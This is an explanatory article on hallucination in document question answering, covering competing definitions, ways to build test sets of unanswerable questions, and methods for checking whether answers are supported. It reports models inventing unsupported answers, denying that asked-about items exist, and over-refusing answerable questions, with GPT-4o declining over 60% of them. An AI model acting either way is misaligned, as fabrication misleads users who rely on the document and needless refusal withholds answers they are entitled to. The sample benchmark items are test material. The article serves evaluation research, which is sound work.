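# Hallucination in document question answering: measuring answers the document does not support, and how training data affects them

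## What counts as an answer from outside the document

Grounded question answering is the task of answering a question using only a particular document. A large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing, usually does this. For example, a lawyer might give it a contract and ask for the notice period, or a nurse might give it treatment guidelines and ask for a dose. The text that comes with the question is the *supplied context*. If it contains the answer, the model should give that answer. Otherwise, the model should report that the answer isn't there.

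Models often answer a question even when the document does not support an answer, and they do so in the same fluent prose as when it does. Researchers commonly call the result hallucination. Some apply the word to anything the document does not support, and others only to false statements, so a claim that a method "reduces hallucination" means quite different things under the two definitions.

An answer that isn't in the document usually comes from the model's earlier training. As a model learns to predict text, it stores a great many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Parametric knowledge* is whatever the model can recall from its weights without consulting a source. Developers usually follow this training with *fine-tuning*, a shorter round on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with the replies the developers want. Fine-tuning can add facts, but it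 also teaches habits, including whether to answer or decline.

Many products search for relevant text instead of asking the user to supply a document. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, the system searches a collection, such as a company's help pages, for passages that resemble the question and gives them to the model as context. This gives the model access to recent or private facts, but the model can still use its parametric knowledge. It can therefore produce an answer even when the search returns the wrong passages, and the user may never see what the search found.

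### A pamphlet and five replies

Suppose a town pamphlet lists the public library's opening hours but contains nothing about the building's history. A resident gives the pamphlet to a model and asks when the library was built. This is an *unanswerable question* because nobody can derive the answer, 1931, from the supplied context, even if it is easy to find elsewhere.

The model might reply that the pamphlet gives no date. This is an *abstention*, and here it is correct. *JDocQA* (Onami, Kurita and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 11,600 questions on Japanese public documents, many of them municipal pamphlets, sets "not mentioned in the text" as the target reply for questions of this kind. An abstention is a claim about the pamphlet, not the library, and it can be wrong. If the resident had asked for Saturday's closing time, "not mentioned" would have been a *false abstention*.

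The model might instead reply "1931", which is correct and which it learned in training, or "1954", which is false. Both are *unsupported answers*, meaning that the supplied context does not establish them, whether or not they are true. A resident who has only the pamphlet cannot tell which year is correct.

A fourth reply, that the town has no library, is a *premise denial*, in which the model asserts without evidence that the thing asked about does not exist. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) studied this behaviour with questions about features of the video game Minecraft that its wiki documented only after the cut-off date of the supplied documents. One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older wiki pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the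 answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item, gave it 0 points, and offered the figure for golden armor. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, tested without any documents, made up an answer of 8.

A premise denial settles the question without evidence, unlike an abstention, which leaves it open. It is easily mistaken for caution because the model appears to be declining the question. Thakur and colleagues treat the denial as unjustified even when it happens to be right. They also worry that, while a player may well know that the item has just come out, another AI program acting on the answer may not detect a problem.

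The library example is cruder than the Minecraft one, because a pamphlet that prints a library's hours is fairly good evidence that the library exists. In a purer case, the resident asks when the children's wing opened, and the model replies that there is no children's wing. That may be true, but nothing in the pamphlet settles it unless the pamphlet is meant to list every part of the building.

Finally, suppose the resident asks about Saturday and the model replies that the library closes at eight, but the pamphlet lists five o'clock. This time the context did contain the answer, and the reply contradicts it.

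### Which of these are hallucinations?

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Most later work uses a distinction from summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count as hallucination any span of a summary that the input document does not support, and they split these spans by where the material came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination, such as closing at eight, misrepresents something in the document. An *extrinsic* one, such as either of the years, adds something the document doesn't contain.

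Later authors often shorten this to "contradicts the source" versus "adds to the source", which is slightly narrower than the original. One of the 2020 summaries called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentioned Khan as a candidate and did not confirm that he had held the office. Maynez and colleagues classified the error as intrinsic, although no sentence in the article explicitly rules it out.

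In this scheme, a hallucination can be true or false. A *factual hallucination* is correct information that is not in the document. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applies the same division to individual names, dates and places.

Onami and colleagues take the same view, describing hallucination as models generating answers "that do not appear in context texts". Taken literally, this is too strict for their own dataset, where some numerical answers have to be calculated from figures in the document, so the sensible reading is "cannot be derived from the context".

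Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework that Hannah Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023, treats the question as one of attribution. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states the AIS test for question answering roughly as follows: given the information in this context, is it true that the answer to this question is A? The test does not depend on whether A is true in the world. The paper's own notion of sufficient context requires only that the context allow some plausible answer, with no particular answer given in advance.

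In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) distinguish *faithfulness*, whether the retrieved passages entail a claim, from *factuality*, whether established knowledge supports it. They argue that only a failure of factuality should be called hallucination. A recent survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), defines hallucination more broadly, as content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence".

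The table crosses support with truth and shows which replies count as hallucinations under each definition.

| | Supported and true | Supported but false | Unsupported but true | Unsupported and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Closes at five on Saturday" | The same reply, after the town has cut Saturday hours | "Built in 1931" | "Built in 1954" |
| Onami and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes |
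| Maynez and colleagues | no | no | yes (factual hallucination) | yes |
| AIS | no (attributable) | no (attributable) | not attributable | not attributable |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes |
| Alansari and Luqman | no | yes | yes | yes |

Everyone agrees about the outer columns, but definitions differ on the two middle ones. The same output can therefore look good under one definition and bad under another.

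A contradiction usually belongs in the last column, as with the eight o'clock closing and the missing library, but not always. If the town extended its Saturday hours after printing the pamphlet, "closes at eight" contradicts the document but is true.

Liu and colleagues try to resolve the disagreement. In their opening example, a model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering would call it true. They propose that anyone measuring hallucination first specify a reference world (what counts as true for the task), a view (how much of that world the model has access to) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when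 two conflict). Each atomic claim in the reply is then true, false or unknown, and the reply hallucinates if at least one claim is false.

This is a very good checklist, but it fits the library poorly as a definition. If the pamphlet is the reference world, "built in 1931" and "built in 1954" are both unknown, and Liu and colleagues say explicitly that an unknown claim is not automatically a hallucination. An invented year therefore doesn't count as one unless the person designing the test adds the town's records to the reference world or sets a rule for unknowns. Inventing a specific answer when the document has none is the central failure in grounded question answering, and this definition depends on such additions to catch it.

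### The true answer that isn't in the pamphlet

One argument for not counting "1931" as a failure is that people also add information from outside a document when they summarize it. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check 500 BBC articles against the one-sentence introductions that journalists had written for them. In 76.9% of these introductions, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. Most of the unsupported material was additional information, presumably true, and few people would fault the journalists for using what they knew. Maynez and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are acceptable in a summary if they make it better and agree with the document and background knowledge.

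A correct answer can also be useful when the document does not support it. The resident wanted a year, and 1931 is the right one. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that in fact-checking the output of a RAG system, catching false claims matters more than catching unsupported ones. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that answers when the context and its own knowledge are together sufficient. In their tests, strong models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions for which the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers remained after they excluded questions a model could answer without any context, so recall does not account for all of them. A rule that a model must not answer without support from the document would rule out all these correct answers.

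The simplest of the arguments for the strict view is traceability. The resident can check the Saturday hours by turning to the page, but no page gives the 1931 date. That may not matter much for a library, but it matters a good deal for a dose or a notice period, and most of all where the document is supposed to differ from general knowledge. For example, if a shop gives customers fourteen days to return goods, a model that draws on its training data could tell them thirty, because that is the usual figure.

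Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) take the strict side in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. They call a wrong answer a factual hallucination, and any answer without support from the system's documents a grounding violation, even if it is right. They tested three commercial RAG products, one of them sold by their own employer, on 18 factual questions after checking that the collection did not contain the answers. They put each question to each product three times. The products answered in 74 trials, and all 74 answers count as grounding violations, although 45 were true.

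In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, whereas Do Rosario and colleagues found that 29 of the 74 answers were false. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and 18 questions are a small sample, but when about three in five answers are right, users may stop checking them even though they shouldn't. Do Rosario and colleagues also point out that memory is often right on questions about public facts, and that an ordinary accuracy score gives a remembered answer the same credit as one taken from the documents. On a private collection, there may be nothing correct to remember, and they expect the same tendency to answer to produce confident fabrication. They did not test this, since their questions were all about public facts, but it seems a fair inference given how many answers were already false.

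Facts a model learned in training can also become outdated. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) sorts unsupported content in summaries into factual, non-verifiable and *outdated*, meaning content that used to be true. If the town opened a new library building last year, "1931" was true when the model learned it and is false now. The model has no way to detect the change, and its reply can be just as fluent when the answer is out of date.

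The permissive definition is also hard to apply in practice, because some claims are difficult to verify. Fadeeva and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web to label claims as true or false. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time, so people had to check all of those by hand. On one portion of the data, this raised overall accuracy from 78% to 91%. They then dropped the claims that nobody could verify. A claim about when a small-town library was built could easily be among them, even though checking whether the pamphlet supports it requires only the pamphlet.

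This is a reason to record whether the document supports an answer separately from whether the answer is true. It doesn't show that "1931" is as bad as "1954". Whether an unsupported answer is a fault depends on what the user or developer asked the model to do.

If the resident says "answer only from this pamphlet, and tell me if the answer isn't there", answering "1931" from memory breaks the instruction even if the year is correct. If the resident says "help me find out about the town; here is a pamphlet to start with", the same reply is welcome, preferably with a note that the year comes from elsewhere. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on a method for detecting unsupported text, draws a similar distinction. Flagging plausible but unsupported advice is desirable in a company's customer support, where the system has to answer from the company's documents alone, but suppressing all such content may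 restrict an open-ended assistant too much.

Thakur and colleagues built their benchmark for the looser arrangement, in which a model may use both the documents and its memory. A question is unanswerable in their benchmark only if neither source contains the answer, so they chose game features that came out after both cut-off dates. They also tried a strict context-only prompt from another benchmark and found that it made models decline many questions that the documents did answer.

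The instruction to rely on the documents is sometimes missing. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, two of the three products received a message telling them to rely on the documents, with wording for declining. The third, their employer's product, did not receive the wording for declining because its platform does not accept such a message with each request. They still count its true answers from outside the documents as violations, based on what they call the implicit contract of such products, that the system will answer from the customer's documents or say it cannot. Many buyers would agree, but this is an assumption about what buyers want, and some could reasonably want the true answer even when it is not in their documents.

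### Borderline cases

So far the pamphlet has either contained the answer or not. Often it is less clear.

Paraphrases are easy to classify. For example, "shut on Mondays" fairly restates "open Tuesday to Saturday". Maynez and colleagues exclude paraphrases from hallucination, along with anything a reader can infer from the document.

Joren and colleagues allow a model to infer an answer by combining facts from several sentences, but not to supply a missing link. For example, a model can't conclude that Bob was born in New York from the fact that his mother was, unless the context also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Now suppose the pamphlet says that the library opened in the same year as the town hall, and four pages later says that the town hall opened in 1931. The model can conclude that the library *opened* in 1931. But the resident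 asked when it was *built*, and a library can open in an older building, so a careful reply would give 1931 only as the year the library opened.

The same applies to arithmetic. The pamphlet lists five days of eight hours, so an answer of forty hours a week is supported even though the number forty appears nowhere in the text. An answer of 2,080 hours a year is not supported, because multiplying forty by fifty-two is correct only if the library never closes for a holiday.

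Common knowledge is a harder case, because judging whether a document supports an answer almost always requires some. In another example from Joren and colleagues, the context places Ali in Paris, which could be in France or Texas, and adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. They accept this as enough to conclude that Ali lives in France, since no train runs from Texas to France. The context does not include that fact, so the reader has to know it already. Maynez and colleagues, however, describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting the two, and they count "President Obama" in a summary of it as an intrinsic hallucination. Both judgments are defensible, but they are not obviously consistent.

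*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of model-written summaries, uses categories that include "benign" and "questionable" instead of a yes-or-no label. Benign text is clearly unsupported by the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic backs it up, so a reader would accept or welcome it. Text is questionable when its classification depends on whom you ask.

The number of hallucinations in a dataset depends on what counts as unsupported. RAGTruth is a collection of model outputs in which annotators marked the spans that the supplied passages did not support. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original marks with a revised set and finds 1,546 outputs on which the two disagree. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked nothing. Of the 3,540 newly marked spans, 39% were generalizations beyond the evidence,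 18% were inferences stated as fact, and 8% came from prior knowledge overriding the text, as when the model wrote "John Doe" for a plaintiff named "Joe Doe" in the passage. The revised marks are not necessarily correct.

The definitions mostly do not address hedging. "Probably around 1930" is a weaker claim than "1931", and Liu and colleagues insist that a test should not treat "X is likely true" the same as "X is true". In grounded question answering, however, the hedge does not help much, because the pamphlet supports "probably around 1930" no better than "1931", and a resident will come away with a date either way.

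Sometimes the document is wrong. If the library now closes at four on Saturdays but the pamphlet still lists five, a model that answers "five" has done what grounded question answering requires, and the pamphlet needs correcting. The answer is a hallucination by the standard of Fadeeva and colleagues, but not by any standard based on support. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow sufficient context to contain an incorrect answer, partly because they want a label that a system can use while it is running, when the true answer is not available for comparison.

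## Building a test set of questions the document does not answer

A useful test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, with a separate score for each. If all the questions were unanswerable, a program that always printed "not mentioned" would get full marks, though it would be useless to anyone whose question the document does answer. A test with only answerable questions would not show what the model does when the answer is missing.

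A single combined score can mislead. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which about half of the questions have no answer in the accompanying paragraph. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9 out of 100 on the test's main measure, while the best real system at the time scored 66.3. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but declined over 60% of those it should have answered.

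Answerable questions are fairly easy to collect, but unanswerable ones are harder because each has to look as if the document might answer it when it doesn't. The two kinds of question must otherwise be similar, or a model can tell them apart without checking the document for support.

### Asking people to write the questions

Every question in the original SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset) had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could pick the phrase that seemed most related to the question without checking that the paragraph supported it. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore paid online workers to write 53,775 unanswerable questions.

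Each worker received a whole article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The worker asked for the name of the treaty, and a careless reader will give the name of the Act. Workers also saw existing answerable questions about the same paragraph, so that the new ones would sound similar.

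About half of the wrong answers that both computer systems and people gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer the worker had supplied.

The guideline was for workers to spend seven minutes on each paragraph, at $10.50 an hour. That comes to about $1.23 a paragraph, or 25 cents a question for a worker who wrote all five, and at least $13,000 for the whole set before any checking. The cost is this low only because the paragraphs are short. Someone writing an unanswerable question about a forty-page report has to read all forty pages to be sure the report does not answer it.

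Question writers also make mistakes. Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who had written 25 or fewer questions on an article, since many of these people had misunderstood the task. They then inspected 100 of the remaining "unanswerable" questions and found that the paragraph did answer seven of them. A perfect model would answer those seven and be given a fabrication rate of 7%. This matters more now than in 2018, because in some tests the best models fabricate on only a few percent of questions, which is less than that 7% labeling error.

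People asked to write unanswerable questions also tend to reuse the same tricks. In the sample of 100, 21 questions swapped a name, number or date for another, and 20 used an antonym. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports that language models had passed human performance on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, but that naturally occurring ones remained difficult.

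Natural questions come from people who want to know something and haven't seen the document. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions from two such collections, in six languages. Some had an answer on a web page that the search had missed, some required combining several facts, and others were too vague or had a false premise. A team with a log of real user questions should probably start with that log, although someone still has to label each question.

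Onami and colleagues built JDocQA, a dataset on Japanese public documents, by asking 43 annotators to write two to four questions per document without AI tools. The unanswerable questions were to have no supporting facts in the document. They report no requirement for a plausible wrong answer, so some of these questions may be easier than SQuAD 2.0's. The dataset's table lists 1,788 unanswerable questions, but the paper's text gives 1,000 at one point, apparently by swapping this figure with the number of questions that span several pages.

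JDocQA also shows that a question labelled answerable may be unanswerable from the input a model receives. Its annotators wrote questions that draw on the charts, tables and maps in PDF files. Many of the models that Onami and colleagues tested received only the extracted text, in most cases limited to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the answer is in a chart, such a model cannot find it, and the correct reply "not mentioned in the text" is scored as wrong.

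### Generating the documents from a database

A test builder can decide on the facts first and then generate documents from them, which avoids having to read the documents to find out what they lack. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, does this with a method called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, leases and sales visits, and records which clauses each lease contains and which it lacks. Templates then turn the records into leases, field reports and staff evaluations, without using a language model to write any of the text. The same people appear across the documents, so the agent who closed a lease may also appear in an evaluation.

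RIKER has two kinds of unanswerable question. Level L11 questions ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents. The program picks an unused name from the pool that supplied the names in the documents, so it looks no different from them. Level L12 questions ask for an optional detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct reply is "Unknown" for L11 and "N/A" for L12, or an equivalent.

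The L11 labels are about as certain as labels can be, because any specific answer must be invented. But a plain text search for the name would solve every L11 question, so they test a fairly narrow skill. L12 is closer to the library pamphlet, where the document covers the right subject but lacks the detail. Its labels are a little less certain. For example, a lease with no pet clause is decent evidence that the tenant owes no pet deposit, so it arguably supports the answer "none". Roig combines both levels in one fabrication rate, but it would be better for a team reusing the method to report them separately.

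Most of the effort goes into writing the templates and the rules that keep the documents consistent. After that, generating questions takes almost no effort, and a new random seed produces documents that no model can have seen in training. Roig generated four collections from different seeds and tested four models on each. The models ranked in the same order on every collection, and the accuracy of the best ones varied by less than 2%.

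Realism is the main weakness. Roig claims only that a system that fails on these documents will fail on real ones, not that a system that does well on them will do well on real ones. The first study also had few unanswerable questions, about a tenth of each test. The smallest test had 110 questions, so each model got roughly eleven unanswerable ones, repeated over eight runs. Repetition measures how consistent a model is on those questions, but gives little evidence of how it would do on others. Roig added larger sets for ten of the models and used more questions throughout a follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026).

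### Using facts newer than the documents and the model

For their Minecraft benchmark, DeclineCraft, Thakur and colleagues wanted questions that a model could not answer from the documents or from memory. They saved 2,642 pages of the game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025, and the tested system can search only these pages. They also collected 170 pages created after that date, as a source of facts that the saved pages should lack. They split both sets into short passages and produced each question in five steps.

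1. **Scenario.** A language model, Qwen3.5 122B, reads three random passages from the older wiki and writes a situation for a player in under 30 words.
2. **Target passage.** A program ranks passages by similarity to the scenario and picks one at random from the five best that are eligible. It searches the older wiki for an answerable question and the newer pages for an unanswerable one.
3. **Fact.** The model lists up to six facts that are in the target passage but not in a comparison text, and the program picks one. For an unanswerable question, the comparison text is the three most similar passages from the older wiki.
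4. **Question.** The model writes a question whose answer is that fact, and the program adds it to the end of the scenario.
5. **Verification.** A different model, Gemma 4 31B, reads what a search of the older wiki returns. An unanswerable question survives only if those passages neither state the fact nor answer the question. An answerable one survives only if they do answer it and the scenario doesn't give the answer away.

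The advantage of this design is that both halves go through the same steps, so they should differ little except in where the fact came from.

The questions had to be verified because a new page can restate an old fact. When Thakur and colleagues compared three models as question writers, the verifier rejected between 17% and 20% of the draft questions meant to be unanswerable because it judged that the older wiki already contained the fact. They chose Gemma as the verifier because it was stricter than the other candidate. Gemma rejected 11 of 213 answerable drafts as unsupported in a pilot, while the other candidate rejected none of 144.

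They then read every unanswerable question themselves and replaced 21 malformed ones, including one about a creeper (a monster in the game) that had a diamond sword. They allowed at most two questions per passage and ten per page so that a few long pages would not dominate. The benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

Some of the 300 questions are debatable. Thakur and colleagues kept questions such as whether the new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. They argue that a model's guess by analogy may be right, but nothing available to the model establishes the answer. Keeping these questions fits their definition, although a sensible player would make the same guess.

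This method needs a subject whose documentation has dates. Once developers train models on the newer pages, those models can answer the questions from memory, and the builder has to make a new test set with a later cut-off date. This matters less for strict grounded question answering, where answers must come only from the supplied context.

### Altering passages that did contain the answer

Another approach is to start with a question and a passage that answers it, then remove the answer. The simplest way is to withhold documents. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, pairs each question with some documents that support the answer and some that don't. The main test gives the model all of them, and the test of insufficient evidence gives it only those that don't support the answer. Because the question stays the same, its wording can't reveal whether the documents answer it. The remaining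 documents might still contain the answer, so someone has to read them. Two of the benchmark's three creators independently reviewed every item.

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, had a language model rewrite the passage instead. They took questions from ten existing datasets and told the model to remove the evidence for the answer while changing as little as possible, adding sentences where needed for coherence. In one example, the question is whether more people in Dallas carpooled or took transit in 2009, and the passage gives figures only for 2015. A second language model checked the results before human annotators voted on them, with agreement above 98%. This produced about 2,400 unanswerable questions.

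Every question in this part of FaithEval is unanswerable, so a model that always replied "unknown" would score 100% on it. Comparisons between models should therefore also test them on the original passages, which do contain the answers. Even then, a rewritten passage may differ in style from one that a person wrote, and a model could use that difference to tell which questions are unanswerable.

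Muhamed and colleagues partly avoid this problem in RefusalBench. They wrote 176 instructions for altering a question or its passage, in six categories: missing information, ambiguity, contradiction, false premise, the wrong level of detail, and questions that ask for an opinion or prediction. Each category has three levels of severity. At the lowest level the question is still answerable and the model should answer it, so detecting an alteration is not enough to identify an unanswerable question.

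Four language models made the alterations, and all four judged each result. Muhamed and colleagues kept only the alterations that all four approved. This strictness was justified because, on one of their two benchmarks, the models approved an average of 91.0% of their own alterations but only 82.1% of one another's. An expert checked 180 of the items that remained in each benchmark and passed 93.1% in one and 88.3% in the other.

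Missing information, the category that matters most for grounded question answering, was one of the two hardest to produce. This is probably because removing a fact requires finding every place that states or implies it, while adding a single sentence can create a contradiction.

Altering existing pairs takes little effort, but the number of items can overstate their variety. The two RefusalBench sets contain 1,600 and 1,506 items, each built from only 100 original questions. For the first set, Muhamed and colleagues chose questions that every leading model they tested could answer from the unaltered passage, so they could attribute later failures to the alteration. Many of these questions are about public facts, which a model may also be able to recall without the passage.

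### Labelling questions and passages that already exist

A team that runs a question-answering product may already have thousands of questions paired with the passages its search returned. It then only needs to sort them by whether the passages answer the question, using a definition of "answerable" that doesn't require a reference answer.

Joren and colleagues define a question as having *sufficient context* if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer must be the right kind of thing, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question requires specialist knowledge that the context doesn't provide.

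Their rule against supplying a missing link matters most for *multi-hop* questions, which require the reader to combine several facts, in up to four steps in common datasets. They count the context for an ambiguous question as sufficient only when it separates the possible readings and answers them. For example, if the question is what sport Mia plays, and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the context is sufficient because it has an answer for either Mia. A model that replied only "basketball" would still be guessing, so a test builder should decide in advance how to score such an item. If the ambiguity is in the context, as with Ali's Paris, the context is insufficient unless something else in it resolves the ambiguity.

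Joren and colleagues then tested whether a model could apply the definition. They labelled 115 pairs by hand, choosing difficult ones in which the context often mentioned the right names without giving the answer. The table shows how well five automatic methods reproduced their labels. Precision is the share of pairs a method labelled sufficient that really were, and recall is the share of sufficient pairs that it found.

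| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Needs a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% | no |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | no |
| TRUE-NLI, a model that checks whether the context entails the answer | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% | yes |
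| Checking whether the reference answer appears in the context | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% | yes |

The best result, from 2024, is 107 correct out of 115. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%. Searching the text for the reference answer works surprisingly well for such a crude method, but it can find a match when the document doesn't answer the question, or miss an answer that is there. The string "1931" might be part of the library's phone number, or the pamphlet might give the date in words.

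Joren and colleagues also ran their rater on a subset of MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset, whose questions are supposed to be answerable from twenty supplied snippets. It labelled 55.4% of the sampled pairs insufficient. The rater may make more errors on multi-hop questions than on its own test, but an error rate near 7% could not explain this figure. The answerable half of a test set therefore needs checking too, even when it comes from an established dataset.

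Later raters still need human checking. *SkillPager* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether selected parts of an instruction document are enough to complete a task. The model's judgments matched human labels on 82% of 96 pairs. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which the model's three repeated judgments had been split.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave Joren and colleagues' instructions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and tested it on six datasets. They measured how often a method scores an example with sufficient passages to answer the question above a matched example without them, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.784, a small model with the same instructions reached 0.540, and their own scorer, RINSE, reached 0.837. RINSE combines checks on whether each part of the question has a match in the passages, whether any passage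 offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages as sufficient when it reads them together.

These figures are not comparable with the earlier 93%. GPT-6 Luna gave both members of a pair the same yes-or-no label in 26% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each tie counts as half. The ranking also changes with the material. On the questions people wrote for SQuAD 2.0, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.799 and RINSE scored 0.684. A rater works well for sorting a large log, but people should then check a sample from each group.

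### Faults to look for

Unrelated questions are the easiest fault to introduce into a test set. Shuffling questions among documents produces them, for example by pairing a question about parking permits with the library pamphlet. Chen and colleagues show that such a test measures little. On SQuAD 2.0 passages, just counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the same passages.

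Rajpurkar and colleagues similarly found in 2018 that unanswerable items made by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article were easier than human-written ones. The best system scored 83.0 on the paired items and 67.6 on the human-written ones. DeclineCraft's scenarios help because they lead the search to passages that are related but don't contain enough information to answer the question. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, the average rate of correct abstention across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

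Even carefully designed test sets can contain subtler cues that reveal whether the passages answer the question. Chen and colleagues replaced a needed passage with a distractor, keeping the number of passages equal. The distractor shared fewer important words with the question, and that difference alone distinguished sufficient from insufficient sets of passages with a score of 0.941. Adding the same twenty passages to both sets lowered this score to 0.510, but a classifier that saw only the passages still scored 0.743. In another dataset, the number of passages alone gave a score of 0.891.

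The practical check is to train one simple classifier on the questions alone and another on the passages alone, and see whether either can predict the labels. When Thakur and colleagues ran this check on their questions, the classifier scored 0.80 with the names of game items left in and 0.57 with them removed, where 0.5 is chance. The higher score is hard to avoid when the unanswerable questions name new items. They also rejected questions with words such as "new" or "recently", but did not show the list of banned words to the model writing the questions. In a pilot, showing it the list had made the wording stiffer and easier to classify.

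Even if the passage paired with a question lacks the answer, a table, a footnote or another document may contain it. Whoever checks the question therefore has to search everything the model will receive, both for the answer itself and for facts that imply it.

Even when the collection contains the answer, the model may not receive it. In DeclineCraft, the standard search returned the source passage for 91% of answerable questions, but for only 46% in a side test that supplied one passage. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset, for which the search had found every necessary passage. For 27% of them, the answer was lost when the system fitted the passages into a limited space. If questions are labeled by what the collection contains instead of what the model received, a correct abstention on one of these questions will be counted as a false abstention.

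The effect of an answer leaking through training depends on whether the test lets models use their memory. If a model remembers that the library dates from 1931, the pamphlet still does not answer the question, so a strict test can keep it. The model's unsupported answers may then be either recalled or invented, so it helps to ask each question without the document and record which answers the model already knows. DeclineCraft lets models use their memory, so a leak would make the question's label wrong.

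Thakur and colleagues therefore asked the models the 300 unanswerable questions without any documents. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 19.8% correct. Its published training cut-off is earlier than all the new pages, so its correct answers are presumably guesses from the game's general rules. No model with an unknown cut-off did better, so Thakur and colleagues found no evidence of a leak. This check would detect a model that had learned much of the new material, but probably not one that had seen only a few pages.

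### A checklist

- Write down whether the model may use its memory, and label every question under that rule.
- Save the exact text that reaches the model, after extraction, search and truncation, and label that text.
- Produce both halves by the same process, and give each unanswerable question a plausible wrong answer in the context.
- Have someone who did not write the questions try to answer the "unanswerable" ones from the full context, including figures and tables.
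- Check that the context really does answer the answerable ones.
- Try to predict the labels from word overlap, context length, the questions alone and the passages alone.
- Put every question to the model without the context.
- Estimate the share of wrong labels from a random sample, and publish it beside the results. Differences between models that are smaller than this share may mean nothing.

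## Checking whether an answer is supported by the document

A reply is easy to check when the test set labels its question unanswerable, because any specific answer is then unsupported. A program only has to tell answers from abstentions. Checking is harder when a reply is several sentences long or comes from a live product whose questions nobody has labelled. A person or a program then has to compare the reply with the document.

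It is best to set abstentions aside before this comparison. An abstention such as "The pamphlet gives no date" is a claim about the whole pamphlet, and no single sentence in the pamphlet implies it, so many checkers would wrongly flag it as unsupported.

The methods below run roughly from cheap to expensive, counting labelled training data and access to the model's internals as costs alongside computing time.

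### Two collections of human labels

Researchers test automatic checkers on answers that people have labelled. Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built one such collection, *DELUCIONQA*, from the owner's manual of a 2023 Jeep Gladiator. They wrote 913 questions with the help of a language model, retrieved passages for each in four ways, and had ChatGPT answer from the passages. Dropping cases with more than 40 sentences of context left 2,038 answers. Three online workers labelled each sentence of an answer as supported by the context, in conflict with it, or neither, and the majority label was used. An answer counted as "hallucinated" if at least one sentence was not labelled as supported, which was true of 738 answers.

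If the search returns context that is irrelevant to the question and the model answers anyway, the answer also counts as hallucinated. This is right for grounded question answering, but it gives the same label to two different faults, making claims the context doesn't support and answering from irrelevant context. Suppose a driver asks how to set the clock, the search returns a page on tire pressure, and the model accurately repeats the tire advice. The context supports every sentence of that answer, so a checker that only compares sentences with the context will pass it and be marked wrong.

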